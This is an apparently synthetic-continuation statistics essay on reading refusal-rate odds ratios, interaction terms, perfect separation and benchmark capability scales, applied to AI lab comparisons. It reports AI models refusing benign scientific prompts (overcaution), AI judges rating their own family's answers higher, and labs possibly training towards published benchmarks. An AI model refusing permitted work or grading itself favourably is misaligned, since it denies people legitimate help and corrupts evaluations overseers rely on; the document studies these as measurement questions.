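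The software chooses the constants that make the observed answers most probable, a method called *maximum likelihood*. The odds ratio for Anthropic is e<sup>*b*</sup>. Weidener and colleagues estimate it at 21.03, so *b* is about 3.05.

An odds ratio of 21 means that the odds of refusal are 21 times as high for Anthropic's models, not that they refuse 21 times as often. Norton, Wang and Ai warn in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models* that researchers often confuse the two, which is harmless only when the event is rare. On borderline prompts, Anthropic's models refused 93.1% of the time and the others 16.5%. That is 5.6 times as often, but the odds ratio is 68. RefusalBench makes this mistake when it describes benign enzyme-design prompts as "45.5× more likely" to meet a refusal from Anthropic's models than structure-prediction prompts. The odds ratio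 is 45.5, but the refusal rates are 83.6% and 10.1%, so a refusal is about 8 times as likely.

Odds ratios also change when the analyst adds controls, even in a balanced evaluation. Averaged over the three risk levels, Anthropic's models refused 79% of prompts and the others 18%, which gives an odds ratio of 17. A logistic regression on the average rates at each level, with controls for risk level, gives 22. The ratio changes because averaging probabilities over risk levels is not the same as averaging log-odds. Risk cannot have distorted the comparison, since all models answered the same prompts. In a linear regression, the gap is 60.8 points with or without the risk controls. Comparing odds ratios from regressions with different controls can therefore be misleading.

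### What the two confidence intervals support

Weidener and colleagues report two 95% intervals for the odds ratio of 21.03:

| Clusters | Interval | Standard error of *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 14.58 to 30.34 | 0.19 |
| Models | 5.70 to 77.55 | 0.67 |

For these 18 models, the first interval supports the claim that the four Anthropic models would again refuse far more often than the other 14 taken together on new prompts of the same kind. Even for this claim, clustering by set of three would have been safer, because the prompts in a set share a task and a model that refuses one because of the task may refuse all three.

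The second interval applies to the broader claim that other Anthropic models would also refuse more than other labs' models. Weidener and colleagues consider this interval more honest because the Anthropic indicator varies only between models. They also fitted a random-effects regression and found about three times as much variance between models as between prompts.

But the second interval is probably still too narrow, because it assumes that the four Anthropic models are independent, which they clearly are not. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were given the same prompts 703 times and differed on refusal in only 6 cases. All four models may also share a filter outside the model itself. The judges gave the same reason, safety policy, for 2,218 of the 2,223 Anthropic refusals, and Weidener and colleagues suspect that these come from a small set of standard refusals rather than case-by-case reasoning.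 They therefore attribute the effect to Anthropic's deployed service rather than to its models alone. Correcting for the small number of clusters, using the *t* distribution with 17 degrees of freedom, would widen the interval to about 5.2 to 86 but would not account for the dependence between the four models.

Neither interval supports a claim about a type of lab, for example that models from labs with detailed safety policies refuse more. All four models come from one lab, so they count as a single case for such a claim.

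The 14 models in the comparison group also vary widely, with refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%, a median of 4% and a mean of 18%. Kimi K2.6, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 account for about four fifths of the group's refusals. Leaving out Kimi would raise Anthropic's unadjusted odds ratio from 17 to 27 without any change in Anthropic's models. Comparing Kimi with the other 17 models in the same way gives an odds ratio of 45. The data show that Anthropic's four models all refuse often and most other models rarely do, which is narrower than the paper's conclusion that the lab is the dominant source of differences in refusal. OpenAI's two models, for example, have very different refusal rates of 65.8% and 20.7%.

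Refusal rates also depend on the instructions given to the models. Weidener and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with five models, 36 prompts and four alternatives to the original system prompt. When told to refuse anything potentially harmful, Amazon's Nova Pro went from almost no refusals to refusing 86.7% of the time, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 80.6%. The refusal rates of the two Claude models tested varied by less than 7 percentage points across the four alternatives. The odds ratio would therefore be much smaller in a product with strict instructions.

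### What the missing interaction hides

The regression has a single constant for Anthropic, so it assumes the same odds ratio at every risk level. The actual rates look quite different:

| Risk level | Anthropic | Other labs | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 43.8% | 12.9% | 30.9 | 5.3 |
| Borderline | 93.1% | 16.5% | 76.6 | 68 |
| Dual-use | 100.0% | 25.2% | 74.8 | infinite |

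The published 21.03 does not describe any of the three levels. The following table shows what two additive models predict when fitted to these six rates:

| | Benign | Borderline | Dual-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, actual | 43.8% | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Anthropic, additive in percentage points | 67.0% | 80.8% | 89.1% |
| Anthropic, additive in log-odds | 63.4% | 83.9% | 89.6% |
| Other labs, actual | 12.9% | 16.5% | 25.2% |
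| Other labs, additive in percentage points | 6.3% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
| Other labs, additive in log-odds | 7.3% | 19.1% | 28.2% |

Both models overestimate Anthropic's refusal rate on benign prompts by about 20 percentage points, which matters a great deal to a scientist who works only with harmless proteins.

From benign to borderline prompts, the gap between Anthropic and the other labs grows on both scales. From borderline to dual-use prompts, the gap shrinks by 1.8 percentage points, while the odds ratio rises from 68 to infinity. The difference between the labs at the highest risk level therefore appears to level off when measured in percentage points but to increase sharply when measured in odds.

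The gap shrank partly because a rate can't exceed 100%. Anthropic's rate was already 93.1% on borderline prompts, so it could rise by at most 6.9 points, while the other labs' average rose by 8.7. A change of 1.8 points could also easily be due to chance, because variation between prompts alone gives Anthropic's borderline rate a standard error of about 3 points.

The jump in the odds ratio depends on the five borderline prompts about writing scripts. Anthropic's models refused these 35% of the time, and all 65 answers that were not refusals came from them. In the other seven subject areas, the models refused every borderline prompt every time. Without the five script prompts, the odds ratio would be infinite at both levels, and we could not tell whether it had grown.

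### Perfect separation

The infinite odds ratio is a case of *perfect separation*, where a variable or a combination of variables predicts the outcome without exception. All 940 answers by Anthropic's models to dual-use prompts were refusals. If the regression has a separate constant for that cell, a predicted refusal rate of 99.9% fits the data better than 99%, and 99.99% fits better still. The log-odds can keep growing, so no finite value fits best. Some programs print a warning, while others stop at an arbitrary large coefficient with an enormous standard error, which an inattentive reader may mistake for an insignificant effect.

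The regression in RefusalBench does not have this problem without the interaction term, because its Anthropic constant also has to fit the benign prompts. Anthropic's models often complied with those prompts, which keeps the estimate finite. Separation arises only when the analyst adds a term for Anthropic's extra refusals on dual-use prompts, which is needed to describe the data properly.

As a precaution, Weidener and colleagues also fitted the regression without the dual-use prompts. The odds ratio fell to 12.91, with an interval from 8.59 to 19.42 when clustered by prompt and from 3.43 to 48.64 when clustered by model. They call this the primary interpretable estimate, although their abstract reports 21.03. Dropping these prompts avoids the infinite value but discards a third of the data. The original problem also remains, because 12.91 combines an odds ratio of 5.3 on benign prompts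 with one of 68 on borderline prompts.

*Penalised estimation* keeps all the data. The software subtracts from the measure of fit a penalty that grows with the size of the coefficients, so an infinite coefficient is never the best choice. For a table with one constant per cell, a common version called Firth's method amounts to adding half a refusal and half a non-refusal to every cell. Anthropic's odds on dual-use prompts are then 940.5/0.5 = 1,881, and the odds ratio is about 5,600.

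That number is unreliable because the 940 answers came from only 47 prompts and the models agreed completely on each one, so the data contain much less information than 940 independent answers would. If each prompt counts once, the same method gives an odds ratio of about 280. The lower end of a confidence interval is more useful than either figure. With 940 independent answers, the Wilson interval for Anthropic's refusal rate starts at 99.6%, so the odds ratio is at least about 730. With 47, the interval starts at 92.4%, and the odds ratio could be as low as 36, which is below the 68 for borderline prompts. The apparent rise between the two levels may therefore not be real even on the odds scale.

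### Interactions that depend on the scale

Two other models in RefusalBench show an interaction in percentage points but not in log-odds. Between benign and dual-use prompts, GPT-5.5's refusal rate rose by 29.8 points, from 57.9% to 87.7%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 13.2 points, from 3.8% to 17.0%. GPT-5.5's increase was more than twice as large in percentage points, but the odds of refusal rose by a factor of 5.2 for both models, which is the same change in log-odds.

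*Interpretation of interaction* (2007) calls an interaction *removable* if some transformation of the outcome makes the effects additive. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated observations of an outcome whose logarithm is the sum of two variables and random noise. The interaction between the two variables is significant in a regression of the original outcome but not in a regression of its logarithm (*p* = 0.57).

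A transformation that preserves the order of the scores cannot remove a reversal, because it doesn't change which model is ahead on each type of prompt. GPT-5.5 refused more benign prompts than Opus 4.5 (57.9% against 32.9%) but fewer borderline ones (51.9% against 91.9%), so model and prompt type interact on any such scale. The same is true of lab and subject in the invented dataset, where Lab B trails Lab A in coding and law but leads in medicine.

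Anthropic's average refusal rate is above that of the other labs at all three risk levels, so the ordering does not reverse. A scale on which the gap is constant does exist, but it would have to treat the rise from 43.8% to 93.1% as equal to the rise from 12.9% to 16.5%. *Interpretation of interaction* warns against choosing a scale that is hard to understand just to make the effects additive, and that warning clearly applies here. For practical purposes, the gap does grow from benign to borderline prompts.

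Data Colada distinguishes *mechanical* interactions, which arise from the shape of the scale, from *conceptual* ones, where two factors influence each other. Its example is a person deciding whether to buy a house. If the buyer loves the house, better investment prospects barely change the probability of buying, because it is already close to 100%. They raise it more for an undecided buyer. This interaction is mechanical, since it appears in the probability even if the buyer values the two factors independently.

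The mechanical part of an interaction can outweigh the conceptual part. In one of Data Colada's examples, two factors reinforce each other in log-odds, with an interaction coefficient of +0.25. But when the second factor rises from 1 to 2, the first factor's effect on the probability falls by 8 percentage points, because the probability is nearing its limit.

The psychologist Loftus (1978) argued in *On interpretation of interactions* that response probabilities are interesting only as a sign of something underlying, such as the strength of a memory. To interpret an interaction, researchers therefore have to specify how the probability depends on the underlying quantity. Researchers evaluating AI models have to do the same if they want to measure ability rather than count correct answers.

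### Ability, difficulty and slope

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, specify such a relationship. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale of general capability. The formula is

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α<sub>b</sub>(*C*<sub>m</sub> − *D*<sub>b</sub>))

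- σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability.
- *C*<sub>m</sub> is the capability of the model.
- *D*<sub>b</sub> is the difficulty of the benchmark. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.
- α<sub>b</sub> is the slope, which measures how quickly scores rise with capability. It is high if the benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard and low if they range from easy to hard.

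If all slopes were equal, this would be an additive model in log-odds. The log-odds gap between two models on benchmark b is α<sub>b</sub> times the difference in their capabilities, so the stronger model has a larger lead on a steeper benchmark.

Ho and colleagues estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.26 for Claude Opus 4. The next table applies the formula to these two models and five invented benchmarks:

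| Difficulty | Slope | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4 | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 78.6% | 62.7% | 15.9 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 2 | 6.3% | 3.0% | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 6 | 98.0% | 82.6% | 15.4 | 10.4 |
| 2.4 | 6 | 81.8% | 30.2% | 51.6 | 10.4 |

Neither model has a special strength on any of these benchmarks, but in percentage points GPT-5 seems to have a larger advantage on the second than on the first and third, where both models score near the ceiling or the floor. Using odds removes this misleading difference but not the one caused by the slopes, since the odds ratio is 2.2 on three benchmarks and 10.4 on the other two. Percentage points can also hide a difference in slope, as they do on the second and fourth benchmarks, where the gaps are nearly equal. An analyst who finds that a strong lab does especially well on one benchmark should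 therefore check whether strong models from other labs do too.

As in the additive model, the zero point is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving the slopes changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index now uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

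They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using least squares with a penalty on large values. They think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because almost all models score close to zero on these, where the curve is flat and a wide range of difficulties fits about equally well. For the same reason, Epoch AI calculates a model's index for a single field, such as mathematics, only if the model scores between 5% and 95% on at least two benchmarks in that field.

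The formula's residuals are closer to a true interaction between lab and benchmark than an additive model's residuals, because the formula already accounts for difficulty and slope. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two labs optimise for different abilities.

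### Linear or logistic?

The main argument for a linear probability model is that its coefficients are easy to understand. *Scaling In, Not Up* (Simons 2026) uses one for this reason to study how six versions of a prompt change GPT-5's interpretations of a footnote. Its regression includes all interactions between the two features that vary across the prompts, so its predictions are the averages for each version and stay between 0 and 100%. An additive linear model can predict impossible scores. If a lab leads by 20 points in most categories and the others average 90% in an easy one, the model predicts 110% for that lab.

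Linear models also give finite estimates under perfect separation, where logistic regression gives infinite ones. In Simons's study, one kind of interpretation appeared in only 8 of 450 answers, all to prompts with the same one of the two sets of examples that Simons added to some prompts. A linear regression still gives an ordinary difference in percentage points here, but its standard errors are less trustworthy because they are calculated as if a rate of exactly 0 were certain.

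According to Data Colada, many economists use linear models to avoid the difficulties of interactions in logistic regression, but this only hides the problem of scale. A ceiling still produces mechanical interactions in percentage points, and the regression does not distinguish them from conceptual ones.

The usual argument for logistic regression is that linear estimates are biased near a floor or ceiling. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* points out that this argument assumes an unbounded trait behind the bounded score. The assumption is plausible for mathematical ability, which can keep growing after a model gets every question right. It is less obviously relevant to refusals if the goal is to measure how many requests fail.

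Logistic regression makes interactions harder to interpret. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, showed that the interaction coefficient is not the interaction in probabilities and can even have the opposite sign. For two indicator variables with coefficients *b*<sub>1</sub> and *b*<sub>2</sub>, an interaction coefficient *b*<sub>12</sub> and a constant *c*, the interaction in probabilities is the double difference

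σ(*c* + *b*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub> + *b*<sub>12</sub>) − σ(*c* + *b*<sub>1</sub>) − σ(*c* + *b*<sub>2</sub>) + σ(*c*)

The interaction in probabilities is usually not zero when *b*<sub>12</sub> is zero. The additive logistic model of the refusal rates has no interaction term, but the gaps it predicts between Anthropic and the other labs are 56 percentage points on benign prompts, 65 on borderline and 61 on dual-use. Testing *b*<sub>12</sub> therefore does not test the interaction in probabilities. Ai and Norton found 72 economics articles with interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly.

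Others have objected to their conclusion that researchers should calculate and test the double difference in probabilities. Greene (2010), in *Testing hypotheses about interaction terms in nonlinear models*, replied that such tests are not necessarily informative and proposed ways of examining the effects without them. According to Data Colada, Greene recommends plotting the effect at every value instead of averaging it, because large positive and negative interactions can average to nearly zero. The statistician Gelman (2013) thinks that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear model.

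*The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term* (Puhani, 2012) gives the most useful method for measuring a lab's advantage on its own benchmark. The method isolates the advantage by comparing the actual outcome with the outcome the model predicts when the interaction coefficient is set to zero. The double difference in probabilities mixes that advantage with the interaction that a nonlinear model produces even when the coefficient is zero.

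In the invented dataset, Lab B's double difference in medicine is about 0.79 in log-odds. Removing it lowers Lab B's predicted score from 58% to 39%, so the own-benchmark advantage is about 19 points, compared with 18 in the linear model. The two methods agree because most of the scores are far from 0 and 100%. When they disagree, it is usually because some scores are near one of those limits. The analyst should then report the rate in every cell before choosing a scale.

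Data Colada recommends probabilities when the outcome itself matters and log-odds when the outcome is a proxy for something else. A laboratory choosing a model for dual-use research needs percentage points, which show that about 75 more of every 100 requests would fail with one of Anthropic's models than with an average model from the other labs. On either scale, these prompts cannot show whether Anthropic's safeguards react more strongly than other labs' safeguards to the step from borderline to dual-use. A researcher studying that question would need borderline prompts that Anthropic's models sometimes answer in all eight subject areas, and dual-use prompts that they do not always refuse.

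## What can produce a lab-specific advantage

Lab B scores 18 percentage points higher on its own medicine benchmark than the other results in the invented dataset predict. A positive coefficient does not identify the cause of this gap, even if the gap is not an artefact of the percentage scale. Lab B may have trained its model on the benchmark or on similar material, or the model may simply be good at medicine. The grader may favour Lab B's answers, the test settings may suit its model, or Lab B may have chosen to publish this benchmark because its model did well on it.

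To tell these causes apart, an analyst needs new data in which one of them is absent:

| Possible cause | Comparison | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the prompts | New prompts of the same kind, written after training | The advantage shrinks |
| Real strength in medicine | Medicine benchmarks from other publishers | The advantage appears there too |
| A grader that favours Lab B | Outside graders mark the same answers | The advantage shrinks, although the answers are the same |
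| Test settings that suit Lab B | Every model runs again in a second harness | The advantage shrinks |
| Selective publication | All the benchmarks Lab B built, including unpublished ones | The average advantage is smaller |

Several causes can act at once, so each comparison estimates how much of the advantage one of them explains.

### Training on the benchmark

A model that saw a benchmark's questions and answers during training may recall them instead of working them out. It cannot do this with prompts that someone wrote later. The new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the other labs' models have to answer both sets. Suppose the results in medicine are:

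| Medicine prompts | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | Lab B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56% | 58% | 36% | 18 points |
| New | 50% | 36% | 30% | 2 points |

Labs A and C score 6 points lower on the new prompts, so these prompts are a little harder. Lab B scores 22 points lower, so 16 points of its 18-point advantage were specific to the original prompts. With 200 separate prompts per lab in each set, the 95% confidence interval for those 16 points runs from about 4 to 28.

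Using new prompts of the same kind does not remove the benefit of practice. If Lab B trained its model on thousands of multiple-choice medical questions, the model will probably do well on new ones too. The analyst then needs to test the same knowledge in a different form, such as writing advice for a patient. If the advantage remains, the training has produced a real strength in medicine. Otherwise, the model has mainly learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

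### Training towards the benchmarks that labs report

The formula that Ho and colleagues use to put models and benchmarks on one scale allows a broader check. An analyst can estimate each model's capability twice, first from the benchmarks that labs report at release and then from all other benchmarks. If some labs train towards the reported benchmarks more than others do, their models should look stronger in the first estimate than in the second.

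Agreement between the two estimates would be evidence against large differences between labs in this kind of training, but it would not show that labs do none. If such training raised every model's capability on the reported benchmarks by the same amount, those benchmarks would only look easier in the regression, just as a gain shared by all three invented labs would make medicine look easier. The slopes would likewise absorb a benefit proportional to capability.

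The check would also miss training towards benchmarks in the second group, which are often just as public. And it averages over many benchmarks, so it is weak evidence about any one of them. An 18-point advantage on one of 20 reported benchmarks raises a lab's average by only 0.9 points.

The choice of models also matters. Ho and colleagues left out systems built for one benchmark, such as the many specialised agents for SWE-bench Verified, because they would have distorted the capability estimates. That makes sense for measuring general capability, but it removes the systems most likely to show the effect.

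### Real specialisation

A lab whose models are really better at one kind of task should do well on several benchmarks of that kind, including those from different publishers. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses *principal component analysis* to look for such patterns. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of the remaining variation.

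The first component captured about half of the variation. It gave positive and fairly similar weights to all the main benchmarks, so it works much like the overall model effect in an additive model. The second component is a pattern of interactions. These were its largest weights:

| Benchmark | Weight in the second component |
|---|---|
| The Agent Company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | +0.35 |
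| Factorio Learning Environment | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | −0.26 |
| VPCT | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | −0.35 |

In this component, the benchmarks with positive weights test agents that carry out tasks on a computer or in a game, while those with negative weights test advanced mathematics and understanding of images and video. The five models with the highest scores on the component were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o. The author therefore called the component "Claudiness".

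Epoch AI describes the second component as "borderline significant", because the same method finds components about as large in random data. The author still thinks it reflects a real choice, since it fits Anthropic's public focus on agents and coding. They also take it as slight evidence that general capability is not a single underlying ability. On this view, models improve at many things together because labs work on many things at once, and Claude was less exceptional at mathematics because Anthropic invested less in it.

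There are two reasons for caution. The author looked for a meaning only after seeing the component, and a colleague then recognised the pattern as Claude. The method also filled in missing scores using the five most similar models. For a Claude model, these may often be other Claude models, which would make the family look more uniform than it is. Testing the same component weights on later models with complete scores would avoid both problems.

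If the pattern is real, specialisation explains it better than leaked test questions do, because the four agent benchmarks come from different research groups. For the same reason, the pattern is not an advantage on a lab's own benchmarks. A model with this profile would do well on any lab's agent benchmark, so an analyst who finds Anthropic leading on its own agent benchmark should first check how far it leads on these four.

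### Graders that favour their own lab

Many benchmarks use an AI model to mark the answers. If the grader is the lab's own model, any bias toward that lab's models adds to the own-benchmark coefficient. The cleanest check is to have an outside grader mark the same answers, because only the grader changes.

Comparing a judge's ratings of itself and others is not enough, since the judge may really have written the better answers. As mentioned earlier, Spiliopoulou and colleagues use human ratings to control for quality. Their full regression is

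judge's rating = constant + judge effect + β × human rating + γ × (1 for the judge's own answers) + λ × (1 for other models in the judge's family) + dimension effect + error

Each judge has its own β and γ, and each family has its own λ. The dimension effect accounts for differences between the six qualities that people and judges rated, such as helpfulness and completeness.

Each answer has its own human rating, so the regression can allow for a model being better on some prompts and worse on others. The slope β accounts for some judges using a narrower range of ratings than people do. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ, the amount the judge adds for its own answers, is 0.25. If people rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to another model's answer and 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 to its own.

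The real effects were much smaller. Most average ratings were between 0.90 and 1, and the bias was comparable to a difference of 0.02. But this was enough to change the order of two models with similar ratings, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not.

The control for quality is only as reliable as the human ratings it uses. The three people who rated each answer all agreed in 81% of cases, but most answers got high ratings, so much of that agreement would occur by chance. Krippendorff's α, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.28 (1 means perfect agreement).

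Noise in the human ratings makes the regression underestimate β, so it removes only part of a real difference in quality. If a share *r* of the variance in human ratings reflects true quality, and the judge's own answers are better than the others by *q*, the estimated self-bias is too high by about

β × (1 − *r*) × *q*

With β = 0.8, *r* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.05, the error is 0.02, as large as the reported effects. It would look like positive self-bias in strong models and negative self-bias in weak ones. The results partly fit this pattern, with positive bias for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and negative bias for Llama 3 8B.

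Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences in quality could inflate their estimates. When they replaced the human ratings with those of AI judges from a different family, the results were similar. When they removed the weakest models, the self-bias estimates became slightly smaller, but those for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed significant. Quality differences probably explain some but not all of the effect. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because the standard errors allow for unequal variances but not for correlation between ratings of the same answer.

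### A double difference between judges

*K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured favouritism without human ratings. It gave nine models 178 requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI service. Three AI judges rated all 1,602 results from 0 to 10. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were among the nine models, while the third, Qwen 3.8 Max, was not.

Their measure of self-preference is the gap between a judge's rating of itself and its average rating of the other models, minus the same gap in the other judges' ratings. The published averages give these figures for GPT-5.6 Sol:

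| Judge | Rating of GPT-5.6 Sol | Average rating of the other eight models | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.90 | 5.05 | 2.85 |
| Average of the other two judges | 8.11 | 6.09 | 2.02 |

The double difference is 2.85 − 2.02 = +0.83. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the other models about a point lower than the other judges did, but it rated itself lower by a smaller margin. Comparing only the ratings that GPT-5.6 Sol received would have suggested that it underrates itself. For Grok 4.5, the double difference is only +0.11.

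The calculation has no slope like β, so a judge that uses a wider range of ratings could appear to favour itself. A wider range cannot fully explain the result here. The other two judges gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 8.22 and GPT-5.6 Sol an average of 8.11, so a judge with a wider range should still have rated the two models about equally. GPT-5.6 Sol gave Claude Opus 5 only 6.40, which is 1.50 less than it gave itself. This gap could reflect favouritism towards itself or harshness towards Claude, but the double difference is still about +0.71 when Claude Opus 5 is excluded from the other models.

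GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points when all three judges are included, but trails by about 0.1 points without the ratings it gave as a judge.

GPT-5.6 Sol also ranked GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same lab, second of the nine models, while both other judges ranked it fourth. The judges were not told which model had produced which result, but they could still have responded to a familiar style or applied standards they share with their own lab's models. If OpenAI trains its models to be cautious about their claims, an OpenAI judge may reward caution in any model more than other judges do.

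Brueckner and colleagues say they cannot distinguish favouritism towards a model family from genuine disagreement about quality. No person rated any of the results, so GPT-5.6 Sol might be the most accurate of the three judges. Ratings by human scientists would help settle this. To test whether style affects the ratings, another model could rewrite all the results in the same style before the judges rate them again.

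### Questions written by a lab's own models

A benchmark may also suit its publisher's models because of who wrote the questions. A model might find questions written by a model from its own family easier, since the two may share knowledge and ways of phrasing things. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BenchBench* by having AI models write questions for one another. The questions were new, so the models could not have seen them in training.

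One part of the study covered computer science in English. One model from each of eight families wrote questions, and 12 models from the same families answered the 2,051 that passed quality checks. The GPT models did 2.6 points better on their own family's questions than on other families' questions. The Claude model did 9.1 points worse, and the Qwen3 models did 3.1 points worse.

Zheng and colleagues warn that these gaps do not measure bias, because a family may write harder questions. If so, the other families should do worse on those questions too.

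The next table shows this comparison, using the paper's published averages. The second column of numbers is the average score of all 12 models on a family's questions minus their average on the other families' questions.

| Family | Own family's gap | All models' gap on the same questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | +2.6 | +1.5 | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 | −3.1 | −4.2 | +1.1 |
| DeepSeek | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
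| Grok | +0.2 | −0.3 | +0.5 |
| Doubao | +1.5 | +1.3 | +0.2 |
| Gemini | +1.8 | +2.7 | −1.0 |
| Llama | +1.0 | +2.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude | −9.1 | −3.0 | −6.1 |

Qwen3's questions were the hardest for the whole panel, and adjusting for that turns its apparent disadvantage into a small advantage. Claude's questions were also hard, but their difficulty explains only about a third of its 9.1 points.

The remaining 6.1 points are weak evidence that Claude does badly on its own questions. Only one Claude model took part, with 243 answers to its family's questions, so its gap has a standard error of about 2.7 points. The 6.1-point difference is also the largest of eight and would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction. The averages for all models cover only questions with objective marking, while the family gaps may include answers that an AI judge marked, so the two sets of figures are not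 strictly comparable. A regression on the individual answers, with an effect for each question and an indicator for a model's own family, would avoid that mismatch.

For the other seven families, the differences are at most 1.2 points in either direction. Writing the questions therefore seems to give a model's family little advantage by itself. But a lab that publishes a benchmark also decides which skills to test, which draft questions to keep and how to mark the answers, often after seeing how its own models perform.

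### Test settings that suit one lab

A lab usually develops its benchmark with its own software, prompts and time limits, and its models may be better adapted to them. Such effects can be large. In the Harbor-Index data, the choice of harness erased most of Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.4.

Using the same settings for every model may still give some labs an advantage, because the settings may suit their models better. Brueckner and colleagues ran all nine models in one harness, without model-specific instructions. Although Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash could both hold about a million tokens (pieces of text) in memory, Muse Spark's work was cut short in 52.8% of its runs and Gemini's in none. The judges often noted that Muse Spark kept calling tools without making progress, and 26% of its tool calls failed.

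These failures may show that Muse Spark is bad at long tasks, or only that it works badly with this harness. Running both models in a second harness would help distinguish the two. If Muse Spark still ran out of space far more often than Gemini, the model would more likely be the problem. If the difference disappeared, a regression on the original data would have counted a poor match between model and harness as a weakness of the model.

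To check how much of a lab's advantage on its own benchmark depends on the harness, evaluators should run all labs' models in both the publisher's harness and one from someone else. If Lab B's advantage is 18 points in its own harness and 7 in the other, the choice of harness accounts for 11 of the 18 points.

### Selective publication

A lab can get an advantage on its published benchmark just by building several benchmarks and publishing the one where its models look best. Suppose Lab B builds five benchmarks and has no advantage on average. Its true advantages vary between benchmarks with a standard deviation of 6 points, and each measurement has a standard error of 8 points. The measured advantages then have a standard deviation of √(6² + 8²) = 10 points, and the largest of the five is 11.6 points on average.

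New prompts for the published benchmark would remove the part of Lab B's advantage that came from luck with the original prompts. The true advantages account for 6²/10² = 36% of the variance, so the expected advantage on new prompts is 0.36 × 11.6 = 4.2 points, a drop of 7.4 points. An analyst who saw only this drop might conclude that Lab B had trained on the original prompts.

The remaining 4.2 points are real for the chosen benchmark, but the average across all five of Lab B's benchmarks would be near zero. If the unpublished results are unavailable, the analyst can look at benchmarks that the lab committed to publishing before testing any model on them.

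Choosing which prompts to keep can also favour particular labs. Brueckner and colleagues drew 200 requests at random but kept only the 178 that all nine models completed, because some models refuse certain requests. All the averages therefore cover the same tasks, but a model's score doesn't fall when it refuses a request, since the study drops that request for every model. Counting refusals as failures would lower the scores of the models that refuse most, so the researchers should ideally report the scores both ways.

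### Whether labs' advantages last

An advantage that comes from one leaked set of questions or from luck with one model should disappear when the test or the model changes, while a real specialisation is more likely to last. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) tracks labs' strengths in eight categories of LMArena from March 2024 to September 2026. It fits an additive model to the ratings of each lab's highest-rated model at each date, so the residuals are the interactions between lab and category.

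In 29 of the 104 combinations of lab and category, the lab's advantage had the same sign in every quarter. If the signs were random and independent from one quarter to the next, we would expect less than one such combination. The signs are not fully independent, because a lab's best model can stay the same for several quarters, but 29 is still far too many to dismiss. For example, Anthropic was always weaker in English than its overall strength predicted, and Cohere was always stronger in creative writing.

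The pattern depends on which categories the analyst includes. In this study, Anthropic and OpenAI have similar profiles, with relative strengths in following instructions and handling long questions. In Epoch AI's analysis, they are at opposite ends of the second component. Agent and image tasks set the two labs apart there, and this study's eight LMArena categories do not include those tasks.

Raman and colleagues then asked whether labs catch up in the categories where they are behind. They studied 106 occasions when a new model became its lab's best, using the regression

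improvement = lab-by-category effect + category-by-quarter effect + β × (gap to the best rival) + error

The estimate of β is 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. If a lab's old model was 10 rating points further behind in a category, its new model gained 4.8 points more there.

*Regression to the mean* could produce this result even if no lab caught up. Suppose the old model's mathematics rating is 10 points too low because of unlucky votes. The gap to the best rival then looks 10 points too large, and so does the new model's improvement. Because the same error inflates both, it pushes β upwards.

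LMArena publishes the sampling variance of each rating, which makes a correction possible. Without it, β is the covariance between gap and improvement divided by the variance of the gap, after removing the fixed effects. Leaving aside an adjustment for the number of fixed effects, the corrected version is

β = (covariance − *v*<sub>old</sub>)/(variance of the gap − *v*<sub>old</sub> − *v*<sub>rival</sub>)

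where *v*<sub>old</sub> and *v*<sub>rival</sub> are the average sampling variances for the old model and the best rival. The correction only lowers β from 0.487 to 0.480, because the gaps between labs are much larger than the errors in the ratings.

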